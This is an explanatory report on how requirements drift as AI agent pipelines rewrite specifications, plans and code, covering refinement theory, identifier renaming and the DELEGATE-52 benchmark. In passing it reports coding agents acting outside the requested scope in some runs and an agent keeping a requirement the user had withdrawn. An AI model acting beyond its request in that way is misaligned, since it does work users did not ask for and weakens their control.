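# How specifications keep or lose their meaning inside AI agent pipelines

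## What it means for a specification to keep its meaning

An AI agent pipeline is a series of steps in which language models turn a person's request into finished work, with each step starting from a text or file that an earlier step produced. In software, the most familiar case, a developer describes a feature in a chat. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, then writes a specification from the chat, a plan from the specification, code from the plan, and tests to check the code. By the time a model writes the code, it may be working from a short task description, several rewritings away from what the developer typed. If one of those rewritings dropped a requirement, nothing in the task description will show that it is missing.

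Spec-driven development, the practice of writing such documents before the code, has spread fast. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories on GitHub, almost all of them first committed in 2025 or later. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro prescribe much the same sequence: a specification, a plan or design, a list of tasks, then code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a stricter version for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the user approves each document before the next stage starts. The agent that edits the files receives nothing but one task, a list of the files it may change, and a fixed paragraph on scope.

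Agents drafted most of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked with. Most of the 13 interviewees who were not tool makers read them only in part or left the review to another agent. Pipelines with several agents add more rewriting. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request. The orchestrator writes a brief for two workers, and another agent merges the workers' proposals into a decision.

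In this report, the *specification* is everything the user has asked for that is still in force, including how the work may be done and what must not be touched. A *requirement* is the smallest part of the specification that someone can meet, break or withdraw on its own and test separately. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for testing coding agents. A *representation* is one form that holds the specification, such as the chat, the plan or the test suite, and a *stage* reads one representation and writes the next. *Specification drift* is any difference the user did not ask for between the meaning of the specification and the meaning of a later representation of it.

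### A refund tool with six requirements

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to build a tool that handles refunds, and in the course of the conversation settles on this:

- R1: refunds are allowed up to and including day 30 after delivery.
- R2: amounts over 500 euros need a manager's approval before payment.
- R3: never write to the ledger table directly.
- R4: email the customer once the refund settles.
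- R5: hold amounts as whole cents.
- R6: ask before deleting any record.

R1, R2 and R4 describe what customers and managers get. R3, R5 and R6 are side constraints, which are instructions about how to do the job. The owner could remove them and still have a refund tool. R6 also applies while the agent is building the tool, for instance when it clears out test data.

### Meaning as a set of behaviours

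To ask whether the plan still means what the chat meant, one needs an account of meaning that does not depend on wording. Research on proving programs correct supplies one. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, take a behaviour to be a sequence of states, and they specify a system by the set of behaviours it may show. Write B(X) for the behaviours that a representation X admits. Each requirement rules some behaviours out, so the six together admit only the intersection

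B(R1) ∩ B(R2) ∩ B(R3) ∩ B(R4) ∩ B(R5) ∩ B(R6).

If the tool pays out 800 euros and the manager approves an hour later, the run is outside B(R2) and therefore outside the intersection. A run in which the email goes out four seconds after settlement is inside the intersection, and so is one in which it goes out after four minutes.

Abadi and Lamport's definition counts only externally visible behaviour, so how it applies to agents depends heavily on what one calls visible. If that is only what the customer sees on the screen, R3, R5 and R6 rule out almost nothing. For example, a tool that writes directly to the ledger table may show the customer the same page as one that goes through the accounting service. To make these requirements meaningful, what counts as visible must include database calls, stored values and the agent's actions during the work.

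### Refinement

On this account, a later representation L is faithful to an earlier one E when B(L) ⊆ B(E). Computer scientists call such a step a refinement, which may rule out more behaviours but never allows one that E forbids.

Equality would be too strict a requirement, because a specification leaves things open that code has to settle. R4 fixes neither the wording of the email nor the number of seconds before it goes out, and any working program must choose both. If equality were required, every program would count as having drifted. Wu and colleagues compare the programs that agents write after differently told histories of one request. They do not require the code to match either, only that the programs pass the same tests.

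Inclusion is also transitive, so if the plan refines the specification and the code refines the plan, the code refines the specification. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) applies this to the software that turns AI models into machine instructions, where a chain of refinements S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Sₙ implies S₀ ⊑ Sₙ. One can therefore check a pipeline one stage at a time, and a failed check identifies the stage at fault. The converse does not hold, so an end-to-end check can pass by luck even when one link in the chain is broken. For example, if the plan omits R5 but the coding model stores whole cents by default, the code still refines the specification.

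### When the vocabulary changes

R2 gives its limit in euros, but the code follows R5 and stores the amount in a field called `amount_cents`, so the correct test is whether that field exceeds 50,000. A checker that only looked for the number 500 in both R2 and the code would reject the correct program. It would also accept a program that compares `amount_cents` with 500, which would require a manager for any refund over five euros.

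Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register whose initial value is the integer −3 in one specification and the bits 1111100 in another. Whether the two agree depends on the rule for reading bits as integers. Those seven bits are −3 in ones' complement notation but −4 in two's complement, which practically all current computers use.

Once the visible terms have an agreed reading, a *refinement mapping* connects the internal ones. It is a function f from the states of the detailed version to the states of the abstract one. Under f, every step the detailed version can take must correspond either to a step the abstract version permits or to no change, and f must also preserve whatever the abstract version requires to happen eventually. Steps that map to no change are allowed because code often takes several small steps to do what the specification treats as one. Wayne, in *Specification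 Refinement*, describes this as a game in which one answers every move in the detailed version with an equivalent move in the abstract one. The method is attractive because the main part of the proof concerns single steps, whereas a direct proof of inclusion would have to deal with whole histories.

For the refund tool, f turns `amount_cents = 80000` into "a refund of 800 euros". It must also cover operations that split into several. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (Boiten, 2011) gives the example of a grid whose "move" operation becomes "moveNorth", "moveEast" and so on, which requires an explicit record of which abstract operation each concrete one represents. If the code divides "refund" into full refunds, partial refunds and store credit, each must map back to "refund", or R2 will apply only to the one that kept the name.

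A correct program can lack a refinement mapping. For example, if the specification keeps an internal record of past approvals but the code discards each approval after payment, no function of the code's current state can recover that record. Abadi and Lamport address this by adding bookkeeping variables that don't change visible behaviour. History variables record the past, and prophecy variables predict future choices. They proved that, under three technical conditions, adding such variables always yields a mapping if the implementation is correct. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* gives a similar result without two of those conditions. Failure to find a mapping is therefore only weak evidence that the specification's meaning has been lost.

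None of this applies directly to a plan in English, which has no agreed set of states. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the structure anyway. Its compiler, ARTIC, turns a written procedure into steps with declared inputs and outputs. When ARTIC splits a step in two, a language model judges whether the original procedure could rely on the intermediate result, then judges each half separately. Without its correctness checks, ARTIC performed 16 percentage points worse. The compiling models were GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, which newer models have since surpassed. The checks can't guarantee correctness as a chain of proofs would, because any of the language model's judgments may be wrong.

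### The tool that does nothing

A well-known weakness of inclusion is that a system can satisfy it by doing nothing. If R1 is only a limit, a refund tool that never responds to anything satisfies all six requirements. It pays nothing after day 30 and nothing without approval. It writes to no table, holds no amounts and deletes no records, and it never has to send an email because no refund ever settles. Boiten notes the same about trace refinement, the technical name for plain inclusion of behaviours, which accepts a system in which no operation is ever available.

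But besides setting a limit, R1 entitles a customer who asks on day 20 to a refund. Boiten calls the missing condition *enabledness*: whenever someone can invoke an operation in the abstract version, they can invoke it in the detailed one. R4 needs a different condition, because it requires an event to happen eventually. Abadi and Lamport distinguish safety properties, which assert that something bad does not happen, from liveness properties, which assert that something good eventually does. Inclusion protects only safety. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (2019) illustrates this with a cash machine. Trace refinement can rule out endless payouts without matching requests, but ruling out a machine that locks up requires a stronger relation called stable failures refinement.

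Enabledness also helps to separate harmless narrowing from loss. A plan may fix the wording of the email because that choice belongs to the builder, but the builder doesn't choose when a customer asks for a refund. A plan that stops at day 14 denies customers the later refunds they were entitled to request, even though the specification permits every refund the plan makes.

Boiten warns that a rule that checks an operation's effect only in situations where the previous version offered that operation is not transitive unless it also requires enabledness. Suppose the plan offers refunds only up to day 14, which passes because nothing it does is forbidden. The code then restores refunds for days 15 to 30 but pays large ones in that period without approval. This also passes, because the plan had no refunds on those days to compare with, so the code breaks R2 even though both stages passed their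 checks.

Overly strict checks can block requests that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues call abstaining "safe but useless", and they always report both the decisions that broke a requirement and those that met every requirement. They replayed recorded runs through a gate, written in ordinary code, that tested whether the orchestrator's list of requirements was complete and well formed. With no attacker present, the gate blocked 45.8% of requests for Qwen3-8B, 22.2% for gemma-4-12b and 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b, all small open models. Correct completions fell by much less (8.3, 0.0 and 2.8 percentage points), so most of the blocked requests would not have ended in a correct decision. For Qwen3-8B, the gate still kept about one in twelve of all requests from succeeding.

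### Six kinds of failure

| Kind | Requirement in force | What the later representation contains | Permitted behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | R5 | nothing about how to store amounts | more |
| Weakening | R2 | "flag amounts over 500 euros for a manager to review" | more |
| Distortion | R4 | "email the customer when they request the refund" | some gained, some lost |
| Wrong binding of a name | R3 | R3 word for word, with "the ledger table" now pointing to an old archive table | some gained, some lost |
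| Unrequested addition | R6 | "ask before reading, changing or deleting any record" | fewer |
| Survival of a withdrawn requirement | R1, which replaced an earlier limit of 14 days | "refunds up to day 14" | fewer |

Existing lists of requirement defects are organized differently from the table, in which every row describes a relation between two representations. *REAgent* (2026), a system for fixing reported software faults, reduces the categories of the IEEE 830 standard to conflict, omission and ambiguity. Conflict and ambiguity can occur within a single text, including the user's first message.

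An inclusion check should catch omission and weakening, since both enlarge the permitted set. Weakening can be hard to spot by eye because the step is still there. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the compiled procedure checked that a referral message existed, while the original also required the message to come from a qualifying source. At the extreme, the words of a requirement remain as background but no longer restrict anyone. Researchers have measured this loss of binding force in messages between agents. Changing a single word can distort a requirement. In Xu and colleagues' example, a rule sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score *or* recent acute treatment, and an agent misreads the *or* as *and*.

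Comparing texts can't detect wrong binding, where a sentence stays the same but what it refers to has changed. The conditions that can lead to this are fairly common. A practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) described agents using different names for the same concept in different places.

The set account handles additions awkwardly. An extra restriction shrinks the permitted set, so it counts as a refinement. An extra feature, such as a discount code in the settlement email, also passes because it breaks none of R1 to R6. Boiten records that formal methods differ here, since traditional refinement in the specification language Z allows operations that nobody asked for and process algebras typically do not. There is a case for holding agents to the stricter convention, provided that the specification states its scope. Abdo and Brom report an experiment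 by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request in 76 paired scenarios when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. Without that statement, it acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. Still, people often like what a model adds. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), participants mentioned additional details seven times as a strength of a language model's rewrites of their requirements. An addition that the user has read and accepted becomes part of the specification and is no longer drift.

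Withdrawn requirements persist because, as Wu and colleagues put it, a conversation is an append-only record while the specification in it can change. The old 14-day limit stays in the chat, and a model has to infer that it no longer applies. In one of their runs, an agent kept behaviour that a later message had explicitly replaced. Deleting the old text may not be the best fix. One team interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* deliberately keeps retired requirements visible so that there is a record of each change.

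### Drift, changed intent and initial ambiguity

Drift is measured against what the user has asked for, which may already fall short of what the user wants. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, separate stakeholders' intent from the recorded requirements and trace the gap between them to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. (Omission here is by the user, not by a stage as in the table.) In their example, a person sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. R2 could have arisen the same way. If the shop owner adds R2 at that point, the existing plan has not drifted, because it was faithful to the specification in force when it was made, but a stage that keeps working from that plan afterwards does produce drift.

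Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners run into two kinds of mismatch between specification and code. If the specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent implements 60, they call it implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document, they call it spec decay. Both cases leave the same specification and code, so a check can show that the two disagree but not which is wrong. Determining that requires a record of what the user decided and when. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right either, since an agent that writes the specification, the code and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three.

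Counts of unexpected changes can overstate drift. Abdo and Brom's workflow compared the project's files with the declared tasks after each block of work, and 11 of 247 checks recorded changes that no task had declared. Most of these changes came from requests the authors made in the middle of a round and from the software environment, so counting all 11 as drift would blame the agent for following its users' requests.

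Unlike both, ambiguity is present before any stage runs. R2 leaves open whether 500 euros is the limit for a single refund or for all refunds on one order. The "once" in R4 can mean "as soon as" or "one time only", which matters when the payment system reports the same settlement twice. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists the three sources of misreading that requirements research has found most consequential: what an "and" or "or" joins, what a pronoun refers to, and which part of a sentence a phrase modifies. An ambiguous requirement has several candidate sets of behaviours instead of one. A plan that picks one reading of R2 refines the requirement under that reading, and it has drifted only if it fits none of the readings. If the plan counts per refund and the tests count per order, both are faithful to the chat, but a correct implementation of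 the plan will fail the tests. Only the shop owner can say which reading was meant, and the answer then becomes part of the specification.

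## When terms and identifiers are renamed

Renaming is the simplest change a stage can make, and in code it can be done without changing the meaning at all. If a programmer renames a variable where the program defines it and everywhere the program uses it, the program runs exactly as before. Two programs that differ only in this way, such as `def f(x): return x + fee` and `def f(y): return y + fee`, are *alpha-equivalent*. They allow the same behaviours, which is more than refinement requires.

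However, the new name must not already be in use. Renaming `x` to `fee` produces `def f(fee): return fee + fee`, which doubles its input. The old name must also be internal to the program. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) excludes names that can affect what a program looks up while running or how it interacts with anything outside it. In the refund tool, a stage can safely rename a local variable from `limit` to `v1`. But if `amount_cents` is a database column and the stage renames it only in the code, the code will no longer find the column.

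Researchers can test whether a model relies on names by giving it two alpha-equivalent programs, which differ only in the names of their bound variables. If the model's answers differ by more than chance, it was relying on the names. That isn't always a mistake, because programmers choose names to convey what code is for and often record it nowhere else. But when the question is what the code returns for a given input, the names don't affect the answer.

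### What models lose when the names go

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of question on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They renamed programs in four ways: with neutral placeholders such as `var1`, with strings that look almost alike, with terms from an unrelated field such as `adrenaline_fd`, and with misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The programs came from two benchmarks, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval contains Python classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, with names that are typically two characters long.

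For the first task, the models described what the code was for, and GPT-4o scored the descriptions against reference answers. GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper under its original names, but after the renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other three models' scores fell by 11 to 20 points. On LiveCodeBench, scores fell by only about three points on average, probably because names like `n` carry little information and the algorithm is recognisable from its structure. GPT-4o also graded its own descriptions, but a bias in its own favour would not explain why its scores fell the most.

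The second task was to predict a program's output. Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single try, averaged over the four models.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Neutral placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8 | 76.3 |
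| Terms from an unrelated field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 combinations of model, benchmark and type of renaming, though with only 37 ClassEval programs, some of the smaller differences may be noise. The largest losses came from look-alike strings, but a model can mix up two nearly identical names when copying them, even if it hadn't relied on what the old names meant.

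A further test gives better evidence of reliance on names. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the published benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old, now incorrect output on nine LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall memorised answers.

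Misleading names can also lead a model to a particular wrong meaning. Shen and colleagues gave each program the names from an unrelated one and asked models to choose between descriptions of the two. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with the original names, 99.0% with neutral placeholders and 76.1% with the borrowed names. Results for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were much the same. When models only had to identify a variable's type, and the surrounding code already determined it, renaming changed accuracy by no more than about three points in either direction. This suggests that a pipeline stage does less harm by replacing a good name with `var1` than by replacing it with a plausible but wrong name.

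These models are old, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python functions with common names from other projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs hardly changed (99.2% to 98.4%), while GPT-5.2's dropped from 99.2% to 75.8%. But GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to 76.2% when they kept the original names and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, so the renaming may not have caused the drop.

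*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a similar test on planning problems, in which a model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none after every symbol was replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many tasks after the change, though it used substantially more reasoning. It often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, but in the four domains it did not recognise, it still solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

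In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on real software faults, using models that included Claude Opus 4.5. Rewriting the surrounding code without changing its behaviour lowered success rates by at most 6.7 percentage points. Renaming local variables was one of 14 kinds of rewriting, and its separate effect is unknown.

Today's strongest models are newer than any of these and probably depend less on names to work out what code does, but they still can't recover information that only the name contained. If a stage shortens `days_since_delivery` to `days`, the next stage may be unable to tell whether R1's 30 days run from the delivery or from the order.

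### Do people do any better?

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of 20 short functions in an earlier study. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading names. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8%, 64.2% and 51.8% on the same three versions. Its accuracy barely changed when the names were uninformative but fell 12 points when they were misleading.

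Among the students with the most programming experience, accuracy instead rose from 44.0% under uninformative names to 55.6% under misleading ones. No model showed a comparable rise. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts reason from structure instead of names. They may be right, but the percentages correspond to 11 correct answers out of 25 and 15 out of 27, too few to rule out chance. The seven models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how frontier models compare with professional programmers.

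A misleading name can also remain in the code after the stage that introduced it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept wrong but plausible names when rewriting code, even where its own comments described the operation correctly.

### Names in requirements and messages

Software tools can check that a programmer has renamed a variable consistently. Plans, briefs and messages have no such check, and a stage can change a term simply by choosing a synonym. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how often agents end up talking about different things. They had annotators examine the messages between agents in 824 execution logs and sort the errors into four types:

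- *Signal corruption* (36.8%): an agent passes on a wrong value or a malformed structure.
- *Data gap* (29.1%): a detail the next agent needs is missing.
- *Referential drift* (27.3%): "Names or symbols do not refer to the same thing across turns".
- *Capability gap* (6.8%): the task goes to an agent without the skill or tools for it.

Referential drift includes using one word for two things and using two names for one thing. In one case, an agent turning an egg hunt puzzle into equations wrote T and E for the two children, Tank and Emma, and sometimes dropped the subscripts that marked the round. In the puzzle, Tank found 20 fewer eggs in round two than in round one, or T₂ = T₁ − 20. The agent passed on T₂ = E₁ − 20, which subtracts the 20 from Emma's first-round count instead. With the rest of the puzzle unchanged, the answer becomes 200 eggs instead of 220.

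Lin and colleagues then built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can ask a short question before the work moves on. In runs on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini doing the main work, referential drift made up 20.7% of errors. A single question resolved 58.3% of these cases, compared with 82.5% of data gaps, where "resolved" means only that AgentAsk did not ask again. The difference is plausible, since a missing value is easy to notice, while a word with two meanings can look clear to both agents. The benchmarks consisted of mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and short programs, so the percentages may well differ in a long software project.

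### From "settled" to "paid"

R4 requires the refund tool to email the customer once the refund has settled, which means the money has reached the customer's account. Suppose the planning agent writes "processed" instead of "settled", and the coding agent then names the status `paid`.

| Representation | Condition for sending the email | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | the refund has settled | the money is in the customer's account |
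| Plan | the refund has been processed | unclear |
| Code | `status == "paid"` | the payment provider has accepted the refund |

On Monday the shop submits a refund. The provider accepts it within seconds, the code sets the status to `paid`, and the email goes out. The money arrives on Thursday, unless the customer's bank rejects the transfer, in which case the customer has an email confirming a refund that failed. In both cases the email goes out before settlement, so the run is outside B(R4).

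Someone comparing neighbouring documents could easily miss this, because they could read "processed" in the plan as "completely finished" when comparing it with R4 and as "handled by the provider" when comparing it with the code. Under the second reading, `paid` looks like a fair translation. Both comparisons succeed, but they don't establish that the code refines R4, because refinement carries across a chain only if the middle document means the same thing in both comparisons. Writing out a refinement mapping would probably expose the error, because someone would have to state which real event `paid` stands for.

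Changing "settled" to "processed" would have been as harmless as renaming a variable if the plan had defined "processed" as "settled" and every later stage had kept that definition. But "settled" resembles an external name more than a local variable, because banks and payment providers determine when settlement happens.

### Glossaries with fixed identifiers

One remedy is a glossary that gives each important concept an identifier and ties it to something observable:

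- `refund_accepted`: the payment provider has accepted the refund request.
- `refund_settled`: the bank has credited the money to the customer's account.

Every stage must then use the identifier wherever it means the concept, though it may choose the surrounding words. R4 and the corresponding line of the plan both become "email the customer once `refund_settled`". (Requirement identifiers such as R4 instead let code and tests cite a whole requirement.) An ordinary program can reject a plan that uses an identifier missing from the glossary or leaves out one that the requirement contains. With the glossary, a clarifying agent can also ask precisely which of the two events should trigger the email.

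Identifiers should be readable. Shen and colleagues replaced external names in a program with neutral ones and added a line at the top linking each new name to the old, as a glossary would. The program still worked, but models matched code to descriptions 2 to 4 percentage points less accurately than they did with a control that also had extra lines. The models were GPT-4o-mini and older ones, and the added lines make the comparison imperfect. Still, the result is a reason to prefer `refund_settled` to a code like `T07`, which a model has to look up each time.

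A glossary doesn't help if it defines a term wrongly from the start. Suppose the agent compiling it wrongly defines `refund_settled` as "the provider has accepted the refund". The plan, the code and the tests will all use the identifier consistently and pass the consistency check, but the email will still go out on Monday. The check misses the error because consistent naming preserves the original definition, whether or not it is correct.

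The glossary may even make the error harder to find, because all the documents now use the same term. Without it, the planner might have written "processed" and the test writer "credited", and the failing test would have led someone to ask which was right. A model reviewing the code will also see `refund_settled` directly above the line that sends the email, which is the kind of plausible but wrong name that misled the models Shen and colleagues tested.

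The shop owner should therefore confirm the definitions before any stage uses them, and the question should describe events instead of repeating the term. The owner will answer yes to "Should the email wait until the refund settles?" under either definition. The answer to "Should the customer hear from us on Monday, when the provider accepts the refund, or on Thursday, when the money arrives?" shows which definition the owner means. At least one test should also work without the glossary, by simulating a refund that the provider has accepted but the bank has not yet credited, and checking that no email goes out.

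## When documents are split, merged and rewritten many times

A glossary protects a term only as long as the sentence containing it survives, and that sentence can be lost when a pipeline restructures whole documents. A planning agent splits a specification into task files, other agents edit the files, and another agent merges them. Suppose the planner divides the refund tool's six requirements into files on payments, customer emails and data storage. R2 (manager approval) and R4 (the settlement email) have obvious places. R5 (hold amounts as whole cents) applies to both payments and storage, and R6 (ask before deleting records) belongs to no single file because it governs how the agents work. If the planner puts R5 only in the storage file, the agent writing the payment code never receives it. If the planner copies R5 into all three files, the merging agent has to recognise the three sentences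 as one requirement, even if an editing agent has reworded one of them.

A person can check one such split by eye. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for measuring what remains after many of them.

### Edits that can be undone

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, such as accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and Python code. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), five to ten editing tasks, and files on related topics that the tasks don't need.

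Every task comes as a pair of instructions, one to change the document and one to change it back. In one pair, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody has to write a reference answer. The researchers compare the returned document with the original and score the match from 0 to 100. Ten of these round trips, each starting from the document the previous one returned, form a relay of 20 interactions.

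Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives only the current files and one instruction. Laban told VentureBeat that the models can't distinguish forward steps from backward ones, so they can't undo an edit from memory.

Some edits would lose information even if a model carried them out perfectly. For example, a document whose sections have been reordered no longer shows their original order. In such cases, the instruction also requires the model to save the original order in a separate file. A planner that splits a specification could similarly record where each requirement appeared and which tasks it applies to.

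Scoring has to ignore harmless differences, so for each domain Laban and colleagues wrote a parser, a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts. A recipe is split into ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. To test the parsers, they deleted K of a document's N blocks and required the score to fall to 1 − K/N or lower.

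They also tried simpler methods, including asking GPT 5.4 to rate how well two versions matched. Among documents that came back at roughly the right length, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers' scores. Language-model judges tended to overrate damaged documents because these looked much like the originals. The same problem will probably arise when a model compares two versions of a specification.

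A model could score well without doing the edits by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. In 93.8% of them, the model had attempted all or part of the edit. It had attempted only part in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Scores after two and twenty interactions

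The researchers tested 19 models. The table gives average scores for nine of them, and the share of relays in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Relays with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
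| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 35.8 | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 | 85.8% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python was the main exception. The researchers call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains.

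Models did better on documents with many repeated patterns than on ordinary prose. After one round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3 in science and engineering and 89.9 in the "everyday" category, which includes recipes. Most specifications are closer to prose than to Python, so the plans and task files in a software pipeline are probably more at risk than the code, and no test suite checks them.

Laban and colleagues labelled each edit with the kinds of work it involved and compared the labels with GPT 5.2's scores over 14,973 single round trips. Splitting and merging had the strongest association with lower scores, followed by sorting items into categories. The researchers suggest that a model restructuring a whole document can drop or misplace an item without anyone noticing. The correlation for splitting and merging was only −0.08, though, so the label is a poor predictor of how any one edit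 will turn out. Scores varied more visibly with the number of kinds of work in an edit, averaging 94.0 for edits with one kind and 82.6 for edits with five.

These scores don't measure the share of requirements that would survive in a specification. If R2's limit changed from 500 to 5,000 euros in a long document, the score might fall by a point or two, but refunds of 4,000 euros would go out without a manager's approval.

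### Rare large losses

GPT 5.4 averaged 71.5 after ten round trips, a mean loss of about three points per trip, but individual relays rarely declined that steadily. The document usually came back almost intact, and then its score dropped by 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. These large drops made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and between 81% and 97% of every other model's. The stronger models had them later and in fewer relays, but they were no better at avoiding small errors. In a pipeline, several clean rewrites in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean. A reviewer who looks only at the final document must also search the whole chain for the step that did the damage.

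The kind of damage differs between weak and strong models. Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting items in the 38 domains where a count made sense. If a ledger of 40 entries comes back with 36 and scores 70 out of 100, deletion accounts for 10 of the lost points, and corruption, where content is present but wrong, accounts for the other 20. Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

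The count probably overstates the shift. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same, so the method treats the whole error as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the range was narrower, from 28% deletion for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat. Both methods show a shift in the same direction, which matters for choosing checks. A program that looks for the identifiers R1 to R6 in the merged document will catch a missing R5 but not an R2 with the wrong amount.

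### Longer documents, unrelated files and tools

To test the effect of document size, the researchers cut documents from five domains to six lengths and gave them to GPT 5.4. Between 2 and 20 interactions, the score fell from 97.3 to 91.4 for 1,000-token documents and from 90.1 to 59.9 for 10,000-token documents. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points at the start of the relay and 3.6 points by the end.

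Unrelated files, which make up 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of the standard test, had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after 20. A team that tested one rewrite with and without them would probably conclude that the files were harmless.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out every file in full. The researchers then gave four GPT models a simple harness, software that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. All four did worse with it, by an average of six points after 20 interactions, even though a model that can run code doesn't have to retype a document to change it. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3.

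The result reflects this harness more than tools in general. The harness had no command for replacing a single passage. Models could have done that in Python, but GPT 5.4 wrote out the file text itself in about half of its edits, and GPT 4.1 did so in three quarters. Models using the tools also read two to five times as much input. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and that they rewrite the whole file when they can't. He recommended narrow tools for each file type, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger. Such a tool can't alter the other entries, but it helps less when the task is to restructure the whole document.

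Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification published after the paper had attracted wide attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody checks the work between steps. The test did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied. The clarification puts the loss at 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python, and adds that commercial systems can reduce it with verification, human oversight and specialised tools.

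That is a fair restriction on what the numbers mean, but Microsoft gives no figure for how much those measures help. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's would require running the same model in several harnesses. *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark of document work, does this with four harnesses, ranging from a fixed set of document functions to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Its models include GPT-5.5. Its tasks differ from those in DELEGATE-52, so its results can't update the scores above.

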